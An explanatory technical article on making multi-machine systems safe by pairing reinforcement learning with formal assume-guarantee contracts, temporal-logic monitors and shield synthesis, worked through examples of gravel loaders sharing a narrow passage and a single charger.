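# Combining reinforcement learning with formal safety contracts in multi-machine systems

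## Why can rewards and penalties not enforce a hard rule?

In reinforcement learning, a machine gets better at a task through trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A formal safety contract states what a machine guarantees about its own behaviour as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and is written precisely enough for a computer to check. Engineers combine the two when several machines work in the same place. The machines learn to coordinate efficiently, and the contracts limit what they may do during and after learning. Researchers have tried the combination on a simulated construction site, on platoons of cars and on warehouse robots.

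In the example used here, two driverless loaders carry gravel from a pile to a hopper. The only route runs through a narrow passage with room for one machine, and the loaders share a single charger. The operator wants to move as much gravel per shift as possible, but a loader must never enter the passage while the other is inside. This is a hard rule, meaning a condition that must hold in every possible run of the system, even if it makes the work less efficient. A score that gives points for gravel and deducts many points for collisions cannot enforce this rule, because of how the learning process uses the score.

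### How a machine learns from rewards

At each step, a loader observes the state, which here includes its own position, load and battery charge, and the other loader's position. It then picks an action, such as driving forward, waiting or docking at the charger. The site moves to a new state, and the loader receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule the loader uses to choose an action in each state.

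Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the model needs no record of earlier steps. The learner normally doesn't know the probabilities and has to discover their effects by acting.

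The standard goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also uses this definition. "Expected" means averaged over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

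Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find such a policy. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, its current estimate of the total reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of what the action was worth. The bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the entry. Suppose the entry for "enter the passage" is 2, the loader receives a reward of 1, the best entry in the next state is 3, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the difference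 is 1.7, and the entry rises to 2.17. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table.

With several learners, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game. Each machine has its own set of actions and its own reward, though a designer may give them all the same reward. The next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of actions that all machines take in the same step.

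### What a penalty does

Suppose a loader can enter the passage early, before the other has left. This saves time worth 1 point. In 1% of cases it ends in a collision, for which the designer deducts 50 points, and waiting scores 0. The expected gain from entering early is

1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.5

so the best policy, by this score, enters early and breaks the rule every time. A learner that ends up there has solved exactly the problem it was given. Raising the penalty to 200 turns the figure into 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1, and waiting becomes the better choice. But now let the loaders improve at steering around each other, until early entry causes a collision in only 0.1% of cases. The expected gain is 1 − 0.001 × 200 = +0.8, and early entry pays again.

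A risky action raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is smaller than the gain divided by the penalty. For a gain of 1, this threshold is 2% with a penalty of 50 and 0.5% with a penalty of 200. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that designers calculate the threshold for their own reward function and compare it with the risk that people would accept. The paper reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and this was one of three checks that most, and often all, of the published reward functions failed.

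Why not make the penalty enormous? There is a setting in which that works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a proof for a model in which every action has exactly one possible outcome and a violation traps the machine in a state that yields −C at every later step. Under the proof's assumptions, the optimal policy always takes safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

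where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and H is the number of steps within which a violation must follow once the machine has passed the point of no return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough when H is 10. When H is 500 it has to exceed 151.

The narrow passage does not fit that model, because the outcome of entering depends on chance and on the other loader. To set the penalty, the designer would have to know the smallest collision probability that could ever arise. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, a smooth penalty typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, and a finite weight suffices only for certain non-smooth penalties under further conditions. Very large weights also make the learning signal noisier and the behaviour overcautious.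 Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that, in practice, small penalties often give unsafe policies and large ones give policies that barely do the task.

The weight also doesn't show what the rule is. *Position* (2025), which covers penalties in deep learning generally, argues that a weight has no meaning on its own because it only trades one quantity against others that may have different units. In one of its examples, finding a weight that met a stated limit to within one percentage point required solving the whole problem seven times. A site with rules for the passage, the charger and travel speed would have to tune all the weights together.

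A designer might penalise early entry itself instead of the collision. This is an improvement for this single decision, since any certain deduction above 1 point makes early entry a loss. But the learner still relies on estimates, so it can learn the wrong policy even when the penalty is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a machine may choose a collision despite a penalty of 100, and lists as one cause a value estimate that extrapolates poorly to unfamiliar situations.

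*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) shows such a failure in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target between two pillars whose size it could not observe. The reward deducted points for collisions and for time, so a short path that barely missed the pillars scored higher than a longer one that stayed well clear. The trained arm passed within 9.6 mm of the pillars. When the pillars were wider than in training, the share of attempts that reached the target without a collision fell below 10% at the largest size. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. An extra deduction for coming close to a pillar widened the gap to 47.9 mm and kept the success rate above 88% at every size tested. This is only one simulated task, but designing the better reward required already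 knowing where the pillars were, and the success rate still declined at the largest sizes.

### Learning by breaking the rule

A penalty changes nothing until a violation triggers it. At a collision risk of 1%, a loader will on average enter early 100 times before the first collision, and there is a 37% chance that it will enter early 100 times without one. Until a collision happens, its table records only the gain from entering early. When one does happen, the learner averages the result in with earlier ones. If the table value is 2.17, as above, and a collision ends the run with a score of 1 − 50 = −49, the update lowers the value to about −2.95. If the loader then tries the action again, six collision-free attempts at the old estimate of 3.7 are enough to raise the value back above zero.

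The usual convergence proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including the forbidden ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) states that a learner can avoid all undesirable states while exploring only if it has knowledge from outside the learning process. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash into a wall. Its score rose over time, but it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With a shield, a component that lets through only safe actions, the same learner never crashed. In another experiment, on a grid with walls and bombs, a learner with large penalties and no shield failed to reach the top score that the other versions reached.

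Training in simulation, which Wagner and colleagues assume, makes this much less of a problem because a virtual collision damages nothing. But the operator then has to trust that the trained policy will obey the rule in every situation, including those that the simulation rarely or never produced.

### Hard rules and limits on average cost

Many researchers accept that one score cannot carry both efficiency and safety, and they keep two. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each state and action, separate from the reward, together with a limit d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

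E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value and C(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost at step t. Constrained learning algorithms search for such policies. The designer now writes down the limit directly and no longer has to guess a weight that happens to produce it, which is a considerable gain.

But the limit applies to an average. If each collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per shift (ignoring discounting), a fleet can have about ten collisions in a thousand shifts and stay within it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a constraint of this form does not guarantee that each run stays under the limit. Discounting weakens the constraint further. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy a discounted limit by pushing violations far into the future. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision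 now.

A hard rule has a different form. Wagner and colleagues write it as

P[ there is a step t with c(sₜ) > 0 ] = 0

so that the probability of ever reaching a state with a positive cost is zero. They regard average limits as the right tool for things like wear or battery use, where an occasional overrun is tolerable, and as the wrong one for collisions near people. A threshold of 25 is a common setting in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks, and it is hard to say what 25 acceptable collisions would mean on a building site.

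Setting the limit on average cost to d = 0 expresses the hard rule correctly. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero implies that violations have probability zero. However, a finite number of trials cannot confirm that a learned policy meets this limit, because it can only bound the average from above. A thousand runs without a collision are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in roughly one run out of 330.

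### Safety and liveness

Rules can also be divided into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A property is a safety property exactly when every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. A recording of two loaders in the passage at once is such a stretch. "Each loader eventually gets to the charger" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it, since the loader might still arrive later. Adding a deadline ("within twenty minutes of asking") makes it a safety property, because a recording can show that a loader missed the deadline.

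Safety properties can involve memory and timing. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below 1 litre and whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. The example also shows why a controller must act before the tank reaches its limit. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second and the valve cannot close again immediately, so the controller must not open it when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank holds 100.

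A machine that never moves satisfies most safety rules. A parked loader will not enter an occupied passage or exceed a speed limit. The exceptions are rules that a machine can break by doing nothing, such as a rule that a tank must not run dry or that a loader's battery must not go flat in the passage. For the other rules, a proof of safety does not show that any gravel gets moved. Most researchers in this field therefore state the safety properties as rules and leave progress to the reward.

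### Why several learners make it harder

With one loader, the 1% risk in the penalty calculation could be a fixed fact about the site. With two learners it depends on what the other one does. Suppose both arrive at the passage at the same moment and a collision is certain if both enter. With a penalty of 50, each pair of choices gives these scores, loader A's first:

| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
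| A waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A enters | 1, 0 | −49, −49 |

If B enters in 1% of cases, entering is worth +0.5 to A, so A learns to enter more often, and B does the same. Once each enters in more than 2% of cases, entering is worth less than zero and both learn to hold back. They balance at 2% each, which means one collision in 2,500 encounters. A penalty of 200 moves the balance to 0.5% each, or one collision in 40,000. The collision rate stays above zero for any finite penalty.

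The learners might not settle at that balance. They may oscillate around it, or drift into a pattern where one loader always enters and the other always waits. This pattern avoids collisions, but the waiting loader never gets through, and the rewards do not determine which loader waits. A shared team reward does not determine this either, because the team does best when exactly one loader enters, and each must still guess which.

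To a single learner, the other machines are part of the environment, and their policies change throughout training. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that it is trying to learn therefore keep shifting, which breaks the assumption behind the convergence proof for Q-learning. An estimate that was accurate last week may be wrong now because another machine has since learned to drive differently. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of machines. Four machines with five actions each have 625 joint actions in every state, and ten have almost ten million.

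Whether A can safely enter the passage therefore depends on what B does, and A has to decide before it can see B's action. The rule for the passage applies to their joint actions, and the loaders can keep it only if something outside their rewards, such as a fixed right of way or a promise by B to wait, determines in advance who may enter.

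## What is a safety contract?

A safety contract specifies what a machine will do and under which conditions. Formally, it is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the machine's surroundings and G is a guarantee about its own behaviour that it must meet only while A holds. For example, a guarantee that one loader will wait outside the passage helps the other loader only if both parts are clear.

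In *Safety-Aware Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous System of Systems with UPPAAL*, Ali, Naeem and colleagues describe a simulated construction site where a loader fills a transporter, which then drives the load to a dump. The loader should load only while a transporter is in place, but it cannot ensure this alone because the transporter might drive off before it is full. A contract for the loader could assume that a transporter, once in place, stays until it is full, and guarantee that the loader never loads without one. If material ends up on the ground, a recording of the run shows whether the transporter broke the assumption or the loader broke the guarantee.

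### From computer programs to machines

The idea began with software. Floyd-Hoare logic, from the late 1960s, describes a command in a program by two conditions. If the first is true before the command runs, the second is true afterwards. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer turned this into a method for programmers, which he called design by contract, and built it into his programming language Eiffel. *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, part of the Eiffel documentation, compares it to a contract in which a homeowner must pay the bill and a telephone company must provide the service.

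A before-and-after pair is enough for a program that runs alone. When several programs run at once and share variables, one can change a value while another is using it. Researchers therefore added a rely condition, which limits what other programs may do to the shared variables while the program runs, and a guarantee condition, which limits what the program itself may do to them. Two machines that share a passage face a similar problem.

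According to *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020), the algebra behind today's contracts goes back to Negulescu's work on concurrent programs, and Benveniste and co-authors reintroduced it for engineered systems of any kind. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone wrote *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) with car and aircraft makers in mind. These companies buy subsystems from many suppliers and often find errors only when they assemble the parts. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues put the competing contract theories on a common basis. Their most general definition of a contract is a set of correct implementations and a set of environments in which they may operate. An (A, G) pair is the most direct way to write these sets down.

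### Satisfaction

In the 2007 theory, everything is a set of runs, where a run records the value of every variable over time. The assumption is the set of runs in which the surroundings behave as expected, the guarantee is the set of runs in which the promised condition holds, and a machine M is the set of runs that are possible with that machine. The machine satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

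so every run that is possible with the machine and meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

Suppose time passes in steps and the loader starts out idle. A fixed condition in its program lets it load in the next step only if a transporter is in place now and is not yet full. The contract assumes a transporter that is in place and not full will still be there one step later. So whenever the loader is loading, a transporter was in place and not full one step earlier, and by the assumption it is still there. The loader therefore satisfies the contract. This proof covers every run, including those where the loader has learned a poor policy, provided that learning cannot override the fixed condition.

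The definition has a loophole because it applies to whole runs. If an assumption is broken at any point in a run, the machine doesn't have to keep its guarantee at any point in that run. A loader that drops gravel on the ground in step 3 still satisfies the contract if a transporter leaves early in step 50. The problem is worse when no environment could meet the assumption, because every machine then satisfies the contract. In the 2018 book, Benveniste and colleagues call a contract compatible if at least one environment meets its assumption, and consistent if at least one machine satisfies it.

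### Refinement

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A larger set of runs in the assumption means that the machine can handle more situations, and a smaller set in the guarantee means that its behaviour is more tightly restricted. Suppose the loader relies on transporters to clear the loading bay within one time unit of the bay becoming full, on slopes of up to 5%. The operator buys a new transporter whose contract covers slopes of up to 10% and guarantees clearance within half a time unit. The new contract refines the old one, so the operator can swap the transporters without re-examining the loader. A contract that guarantees clearance within a tenth of a time unit, but only on slopes of up to 3%, does not refine the old one. Meyer's method applies the same rule to program modules, where a specialised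 version may only weaken the assumptions and strengthen the promises.

A guarantee matters only for runs inside the assumption, so two contracts with different guarantees can permit exactly the same machines. To compare contracts, theorists therefore first replace G with G ∪ ¬A, which adds every run outside A, and call the resulting contract saturated. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), which contains computer-checked proofs of the basic theory, also uses this form.

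### Composition

Composition produces the contract of two machines that work together. For saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The guarantee is that both machines' guarantees hold. In the assumption, A₁ ∩ A₂ covers everything that either machine needs. The second term accounts for the part of the loader's needs that the transporter itself provides.

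Let the transporter guarantee that it stays until it is full, on the assumption that no other vehicle enters the loading bay. Now take any run in which the bay stays clear of other vehicles. If the transporter stays until it is full, the assumptions of both machines hold and the run lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If it leaves early, it has broken its own guarantee, so the run lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The run is in A either way. The pair therefore needs only a clear bay from the rest of the site, and the loader's assumption about the transporter no longer appears as a demand on anyone outside. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that holds for every system whose parts each meet their own. (If the transporter also relied on the loader, the two promises would form a circle, and arguments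 about circles need extra care.)

One system can also have several contracts, for instance one for normal operation and one for faults. In an example from the 2007 paper, a control unit should switch an output on only if two inputs, a and b, are both on. When it is faulty, it ignores a. A second unit switches the output off whenever a is off, unless it is faulty too. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees the correct output. The other assumes that the second unit works and guarantees that the output is never on while a is off. Combined, the contracts assume only that the two units do not fail at the same time. An engineer can see from this assumption that the design covers a fault in either unit but not in both at once.

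### From a sentence to a formula

Software cannot check an English sentence, and "the loader starts only when the transporter is in place" has more than one meaning anyway. Linear temporal logic is a notation for stating such rules exactly. It treats a run as a sequence of steps and starts from facts about single steps, such as *load* (the loader is loading) and *place* (a transporter is in place). Formulas combine these with ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then") and operators for time:

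- **always** p: p holds now and in every later step.
- **next** p: p holds in the following step.
- p **W** q ("p weak until q"): p holds in every step before the first one in which q holds. If q never holds, p holds for ever.

The formula ¬load W place keeps the loader from loading before the first transporter arrives. After that it allows anything, so it gives the second transporter of the day no protection. A better version covers every start:

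always ((¬load ∧ next load) → next place)

If the loader is not loading now and is loading in the next step, a transporter has to be in place in that next step. (The loader has to be idle at the beginning, since the formula does not cover a run that opens with loading.) This version still permits the transporter to drive off halfway through. The strictest reading is also the shortest:

always (load → place)

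The loader's contract then has this formula as its guarantee, and always ((place ∧ ¬full) → next place) as its assumption.

Ali and colleagues use the strictest reading too. Their model sets a breach flag whenever the loader is operating and no transporter is available. They write the rule as a pair, with "the loader is operating" as the assumption and "the transporter is available" as the guarantee. This is looser than the definition above, because the loader's own action is not part of its surroundings and the loader does not control where the transporter is. In the 2007 theory, a component's guarantees can cover only variables it controls. The pair works well as an if-then rule for the whole site, but someone still has to turn it into guarantees that each machine can meet.

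### Building the monitor

A monitor is a small automaton that follows a run and enters a bad state when the run breaks a rule. For always (load → place), two states are enough. The monitor begins in "ok" and moves to "bad" in the first step with loading and no transporter. For the rule about starts, it also has to remember whether the loader was already loading, so it needs three states: "idle", "loading" and "bad". Here are both monitors on the same short run:

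| Step | Transporter in place | Loader loading | Monitor for always (load → place) | Monitor for starts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | ok | idle |
| 1 | yes | no | ok | idle |
| 2 | yes | yes | ok | loading |
| 3 | no | yes | **bad** | loading |
| 4 | no | no | bad | idle |
| 5 | no | yes | bad | **bad** |

In step 3 the transporter drives away while the loader is still working. This breaks the strict rule, but not the rule about starts, because nothing starts in that step. The second monitor reacts only in step 5, when the loader begins again with no transporter there. Both formulas are fair translations of the English sentence, so the designers have to decide which one the site needs.

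### A rule with a deadline

The rule "the transporter leaves within one time unit of being full" limits a duration, but linear temporal logic can express time only in steps. If every step lasted a tenth of a time unit, a formula covering the next ten steps would express the rule, though the designers would have to rewrite the formula whenever the step length changed.

A timed automaton handles durations directly. It has a finite set of locations and one or more clocks, variables that all rise at the same rate as time passes. A transition between locations can reset a clock to zero, and it can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the automaton can take the transition. Ali and colleagues built their site model from such automata in a version of UPPAAL, a tool for checking real-time systems.

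The monitor for the deadline needs one clock, c, and three locations, "not full", "full" and "bad":

- From "not full" to "full" when the transporter reaches its capacity. This resets c to 0.
- From "full" to "not full" when the transporter leaves, with the guard c ≤ 1.
- From "full" to "bad" as soon as c > 1.

Suppose the transporter is full at time 7.0 and leaves at 8.3. At 7.6 the clock reads 0.6 and the monitor is in "full". At 8.0 the clock reads exactly 1, which is still allowed. Immediately afterwards the monitor moves to "bad", even though nothing new has happened on the site. The departure at 8.3 comes too late to change this.

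Under the formula of Ali and colleagues, a transporter breaches the contract if it is still loading at c ≥ 1. A machine about to leave at exactly one time unit therefore counts as late, although their written description allows it the full unit. A designer can also put a time limit on the location itself, so that the automaton cannot remain in "full" beyond c = 1. The model then excludes late departures, but a real transporter with a flat battery will still stay where it is.

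### Why a finite piece of the run is enough

Both monitors can detect violations during the run because both rules are safety properties, meaning that any violation is already evident after finitely many steps. A violation of the loading rule is evident at the step with loading and no transporter, and a missed deadline is evident just after the clock passes 1. The monitor only has to recognise these initial parts of the run, and it can then stay in its bad state because nothing later can undo the violation. Every safety property that linear temporal logic can express has a monitor with finitely many states, although the number of states can grow very quickly with the length of the formula.

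This is also why the "weak" in weak until matters. The ordinary "until" also requires the second condition to come true at some point, so "no loading until a transporter is in place" would require a transporter to arrive eventually. That requirement is a liveness property, which a monitor cannot refute.

Weak until (W) also closes the loophole about broken assumptions. Let a and g be the conditions that the assumption and the guarantee place on each step. The whole-run reading of the contract is (always a) → (always g). If the loader drops gravel in step 3, a monitor for this formula cannot yet give a verdict, because the formula would still be satisfied if the transporter broke the assumption later. The stricter formula g W ¬a requires the guarantee to hold in every step before the first one in which the assumption fails. Its monitor goes to "bad" in step 3, regardless of what happens later.

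Software can generate monitors from formal contracts, and the 2018 book recommends them for testing and for diagnosing failures in operation. But such a monitor switches to "bad" only in the step when the gravel falls. Preventing the breach requires knowing earlier which actions would cause it.

### Where contracts come from and how they fail

Safety contracts usually start from a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the site could injure someone or damage something, and trace each to the conditions that cause it. For the loader and the transporter, Ali and colleagues identify loading that begins before the transporter arrives, and a transporter that leaves before it is full. Engineers then turn each hazard into a rule, and each rule into contracts for particular machines. The set of contracts can still be faulty even if every machine satisfies its own.

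One common fault is an assumption that nobody guarantees. The 2018 book names incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause of failures between manufacturers and suppliers, including missing failure modes and interference through shared resources. On the construction site, the loader needs the transporter to stay until it is full. A battery rule, however, sends any working machine home when its charge drops below 20%. If this happens to a half-full transporter, the loader's assumption fails although the transporter has followed its rule. (In the simulation, the transporter returns for another load only if its battery will last for the cycle, which should make this rare.)

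Composition reveals such gaps, because an assumption that no machine covers remains in the assumption of the whole system. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool for computing composed contracts, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) addresses the same computation for GR(1), a class of temporal logic formulas. A related operation, the quotient, uses the contracts of the whole system and its existing parts to compute what a missing part must guarantee. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) defines the quotient as the largest contract, meaning the least demanding one, that completes the system.

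Suppose the designers close the gap by adding a guarantee that the transporter always stays until it is full. This guarantee conflicts with the battery rule. At 19% charge and half a load, one rule requires the transporter to stay and the other requires it to leave. The designers could give one rule priority, or let the transporter begin loading only with enough charge to finish. Software can find the conflict by searching for a situation in which the guarantees permit no behaviour. *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, writes requirements as assume-guarantee contracts to detect conflicts and incompleteness before anyone builds the system. One example is a platoon, a column of vehicles that drive close together. For later stages, the thesis describes checks on the reward function and monitors that run while a machine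 learns and enforce invariants (conditions that must stay true after every step).

These checks compare written requirements with one another, so they cannot find a hazard that nobody wrote down. The contracts of Ali and colleagues cover batteries, charging, loading, access to the pile and the end of the mission, but not people on foot. That may be reasonable for a simulation without people, but on a real site every monitor built from those contracts could stay in its "ok" state while a transporter drove into a surveyor.

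## How are the permitted actions worked out?

A violation can become unavoidable several steps before it happens. A loader two steps from its charger with one unit of battery left has not broken any rule yet, but it will run flat away from the charger whatever it does next. To keep a hard rule, a controller has to avoid states like this as well as the violations. Shield synthesis finds these states before the machines start to learn. It takes a model of the site and the monitors for the rules, and produces a list of permitted actions for every state.

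### A game against the environment

The computation treats the site as a game between two players, the controller and the environment. The environment stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as how long a load takes or whether a wheel slips. In each step the controller picks an action, and the environment picks what happens next from the outcomes the model allows. The controller loses as soon as a monitor enters its bad state, and wins if this never happens. The game makes the environment an opponent because a hard rule must hold in every possible run, including the one the environment would choose if it were trying to cause an accident.

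Probabilities therefore do not affect the game. If an action has two outcomes, with chances of 99.9999% and 0.0001%, the environment may pick either.

A position in the game is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the site and q is the state of the monitor. When the site moves to a new state, the monitor updates its own state based on the facts that are true there. The monitor's state is necessary because some rules depend on the past. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The robot's position does not show how long it has been there, but the monitor's state does. Goodall and colleagues show that, in the combined model, the probability of breaking the rule equals the probability of reaching a pair with a bad monitor state. The permitted actions can then depend on the current pair alone.

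The guarantee in a safety contract determines which positions in the game are bad, and the assumption limits what the environment may pick. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins automatically once the environment does something that the model excludes. The shield has no requirements to meet after that point, just as a machine under the contract g **W** ¬a has none once its assumption has failed.

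### Discarding the dead ends

Suppose a machine is 0, 1 or 2 steps from a charger and holds 0 to 4 units of battery, which gives 15 states. In each time step it either works where it is or moves one step, and either action uses one unit of battery. A machine at the charger leaves in the next time step and is then one step away with 4 units. The rule forbids an empty battery anywhere except at the charger. The rule depends only on the current state, so the monitor needs no memory and adds no states.

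The procedure first removes the two states that break the rule, which are distance 1 with 0 units and distance 2 with 0 units. It then removes any state where no action is certain to lead to one of the 13 remaining states. Distance 2 with 1 unit is removed because working leads to distance 2 with 0 units and moving closer leads to distance 1 with 0 units. Distance 1 with 1 unit stays because the machine can still reach the charger. The next round repeats the check with the remaining 12 states. Distance 2 with 2 units now has only one good action, moving closer, which is enough to keep it. This round removes nothing, so the procedure stops.

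The 12 remaining states are the safe set, the states from which some choice of actions can keep the rule for ever. In each of them, the shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the set:

| Battery | At the charger | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | leave | work, move closer, move away | work, move closer |
| 3 | leave | work, move closer, move away | work, move closer |
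| 2 | leave | work, move closer | move closer |
| 1 | leave | move closer | dead end |
| 0 | leave | forbidden | forbidden |

A machine at distance 2 therefore has to start back when it has 2 units. This threshold follows from the rule and the model, and nobody wrote it down.

In general, let F be the set of states that break no rule. The safe set W is the largest set that satisfies

W = F ∩ { s : there is an action a such that every outcome of a in s lies in W }

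Because W appears on both sides, mathematicians call it a fixed point. "Largest" matters here, since the empty set satisfies the equation as well. The procedure finds W by starting from W₀ = F and computing

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : there is an action a such that every outcome of a in s lies in Wₖ }

until two sets in a row are equal. The sets can only shrink, so with finitely many states this happens after finitely many rounds. In the example they have 13, 12 and 12 states. The permitted actions are then

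permitted(s) = { a : every outcome of a in s lies in W }

### Why a shielded run stays safe

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run that starts in W. If the run is in W at step t, at least one action is permitted, and every outcome of every permitted action lies in W, so the run is also in W at step t + 1. The run therefore never leaves W, and since W contains no state that breaks a rule, the run never breaks one. The proof makes no assumption about how the machine chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers a well-trained policy, an untrained one and one that picks at random.

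The shield forbids no more than it has to. If the procedure discards a state in round k, every action in that state can lead to a state discarded in an earlier round. If this happens at every step, the rule is broken within k steps, whatever actions are taken. So no shield can guarantee that the rule is kept from a state outside W, and every shield must forbid actions that might lead to one.

This is also why there is exactly one most permissive shield. If two shields both keep the rule from every state in W, neither permits an action that could leave W, so a third shield that permits whatever either permits does not leave W either. Combining all shields in this way gives one that permits as much as possible in every state. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) state as a lemma in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the most permissive shield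 is unique and is the union of all shields.

The argument fails for liveness properties. Suppose the only rule is that the machine must eventually go to the charger, and the battery doesn't limit how long it can wait. A controller that may wait for up to ten steps keeps this rule, and so does one that may wait for up to a thousand. The union of all such controllers may wait forever, which breaks the rule.

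For the same reason, the most permissive shield does not make a machine do anything useful. In the example, it permits a machine to drive back and forth between the charger and distance 1 all day without working. The UPPAAL documentation page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* notes that such a permissive strategy does not ensure progress and may contain infinite loops.

### What one unlikely outcome can do

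Every action in the charger example has had a single outcome so far, which leaves nothing for the environment to determine. Now suppose a wheel can slip, so that a move sometimes uses a unit of battery without moving the machine. The state at distance 1 with 1 unit of battery becomes a dead end, because the last move to the charger may fail. The state at distance 1 with 2 units is discarded in the next round, because a slip there leads to the state just discarded. After four rounds, no states away from the charger remain. The charger states are discarded last, because a machine at the charger has to leave it.

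The safe set is now empty, however rare slips are, because a hard rule must hold in every possible run, including very unlikely ones. For example, if one move in a million slips, independently of the others, a machine that heads straight back to the charger fails only after four slips in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴.

One remedy is to assume, for instance, that a machine slips at most once between visits to the charger. A monitor must then record whether it has slipped. Until it slips, the machine must start back from distance 2 with 3 units instead of 2, to keep one in reserve. If the machine slips twice, the guarantee no longer applies. Designers can also accept a small probability of violation, and Goodall and colleagues describe shields that keep the total risk below a set limit.

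### Two machines and one charger

Now suppose two of these machines share a charger that holds only one at a time. A joint state consists of both distances and both battery levels, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 joint states. In this model, one machine may arrive at the charger in the same step that the other leaves.

In 144 of the 225 joint states, neither machine is stranded and they are not both at the charger. The first round discards 26 of these. In 25 of them, at least one machine is at distance 2 with 1 unit, which is a dead end for a single machine too. In the other, both machines are at distance 1 with 1 unit. Each could reach the charger alone, but both have to go there in the same step.

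The second round discards one more state, in which both machines are at distance 2 with 2 units. Both must start back immediately, which takes them to the state where both are at distance 1 with 1 unit. The third round discards no states, so the safe set has 117 joint states. Sharing the charger therefore creates two dead ends that checking each machine separately would miss.

Suppose both machines are at distance 2 with 3 units. According to the table for a single machine, each may work or move closer. For the pair, the outcomes are:

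| | B works | B moves closer |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | both at distance 2 with 2 units: dead end | safe |
| **A moves closer** | safe | safe |

If A works and B moves closer, A is at distance 2 and B at distance 1, each with 2 units, so A has to start back. B could work for one more step if it were alone, but then both would be at distance 1 with 1 unit and would need the charger at the same time. So B has to go to the charger, and one step later A takes its place as B leaves.

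In this situation, machine A can safely work only if B moves, and B can safely work only if A moves. A central shield, which sees every machine and checks joint actions, can permit all three safe combinations. Local shields that do not communicate at run time need a separate list of permitted actions for each machine. These lists must fix in advance which machine may not work in this situation, which excludes one of the safe combinations.

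These two dead ends matter only near the beginning of a shift. If both machines start at distance 1 with 4 units, they can reach distance 2 with 3 units at the same time. Once one of them has visited the charger, their batteries can no longer be equal while both are away from it, because they cannot charge in the same step. The procedure works without this information because it examines every joint state, including those that never occur. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest deleting unreachable states from the finished shield to make it smaller.

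### How fast the computation grows

Each additional machine multiplies the number of joint states by 15. Three machines have 3,375, five have 759,375, and ten have 15¹⁰, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹. Just recording whether each state is safe takes about 72 gigabytes for ten machines, at one bit per state, and more than a terabyte for eleven. The procedure also has to check every joint action in each state, and a state with all ten machines at distance 1 has 59,049 of them. Brorholt and colleagues note that, in general, the computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

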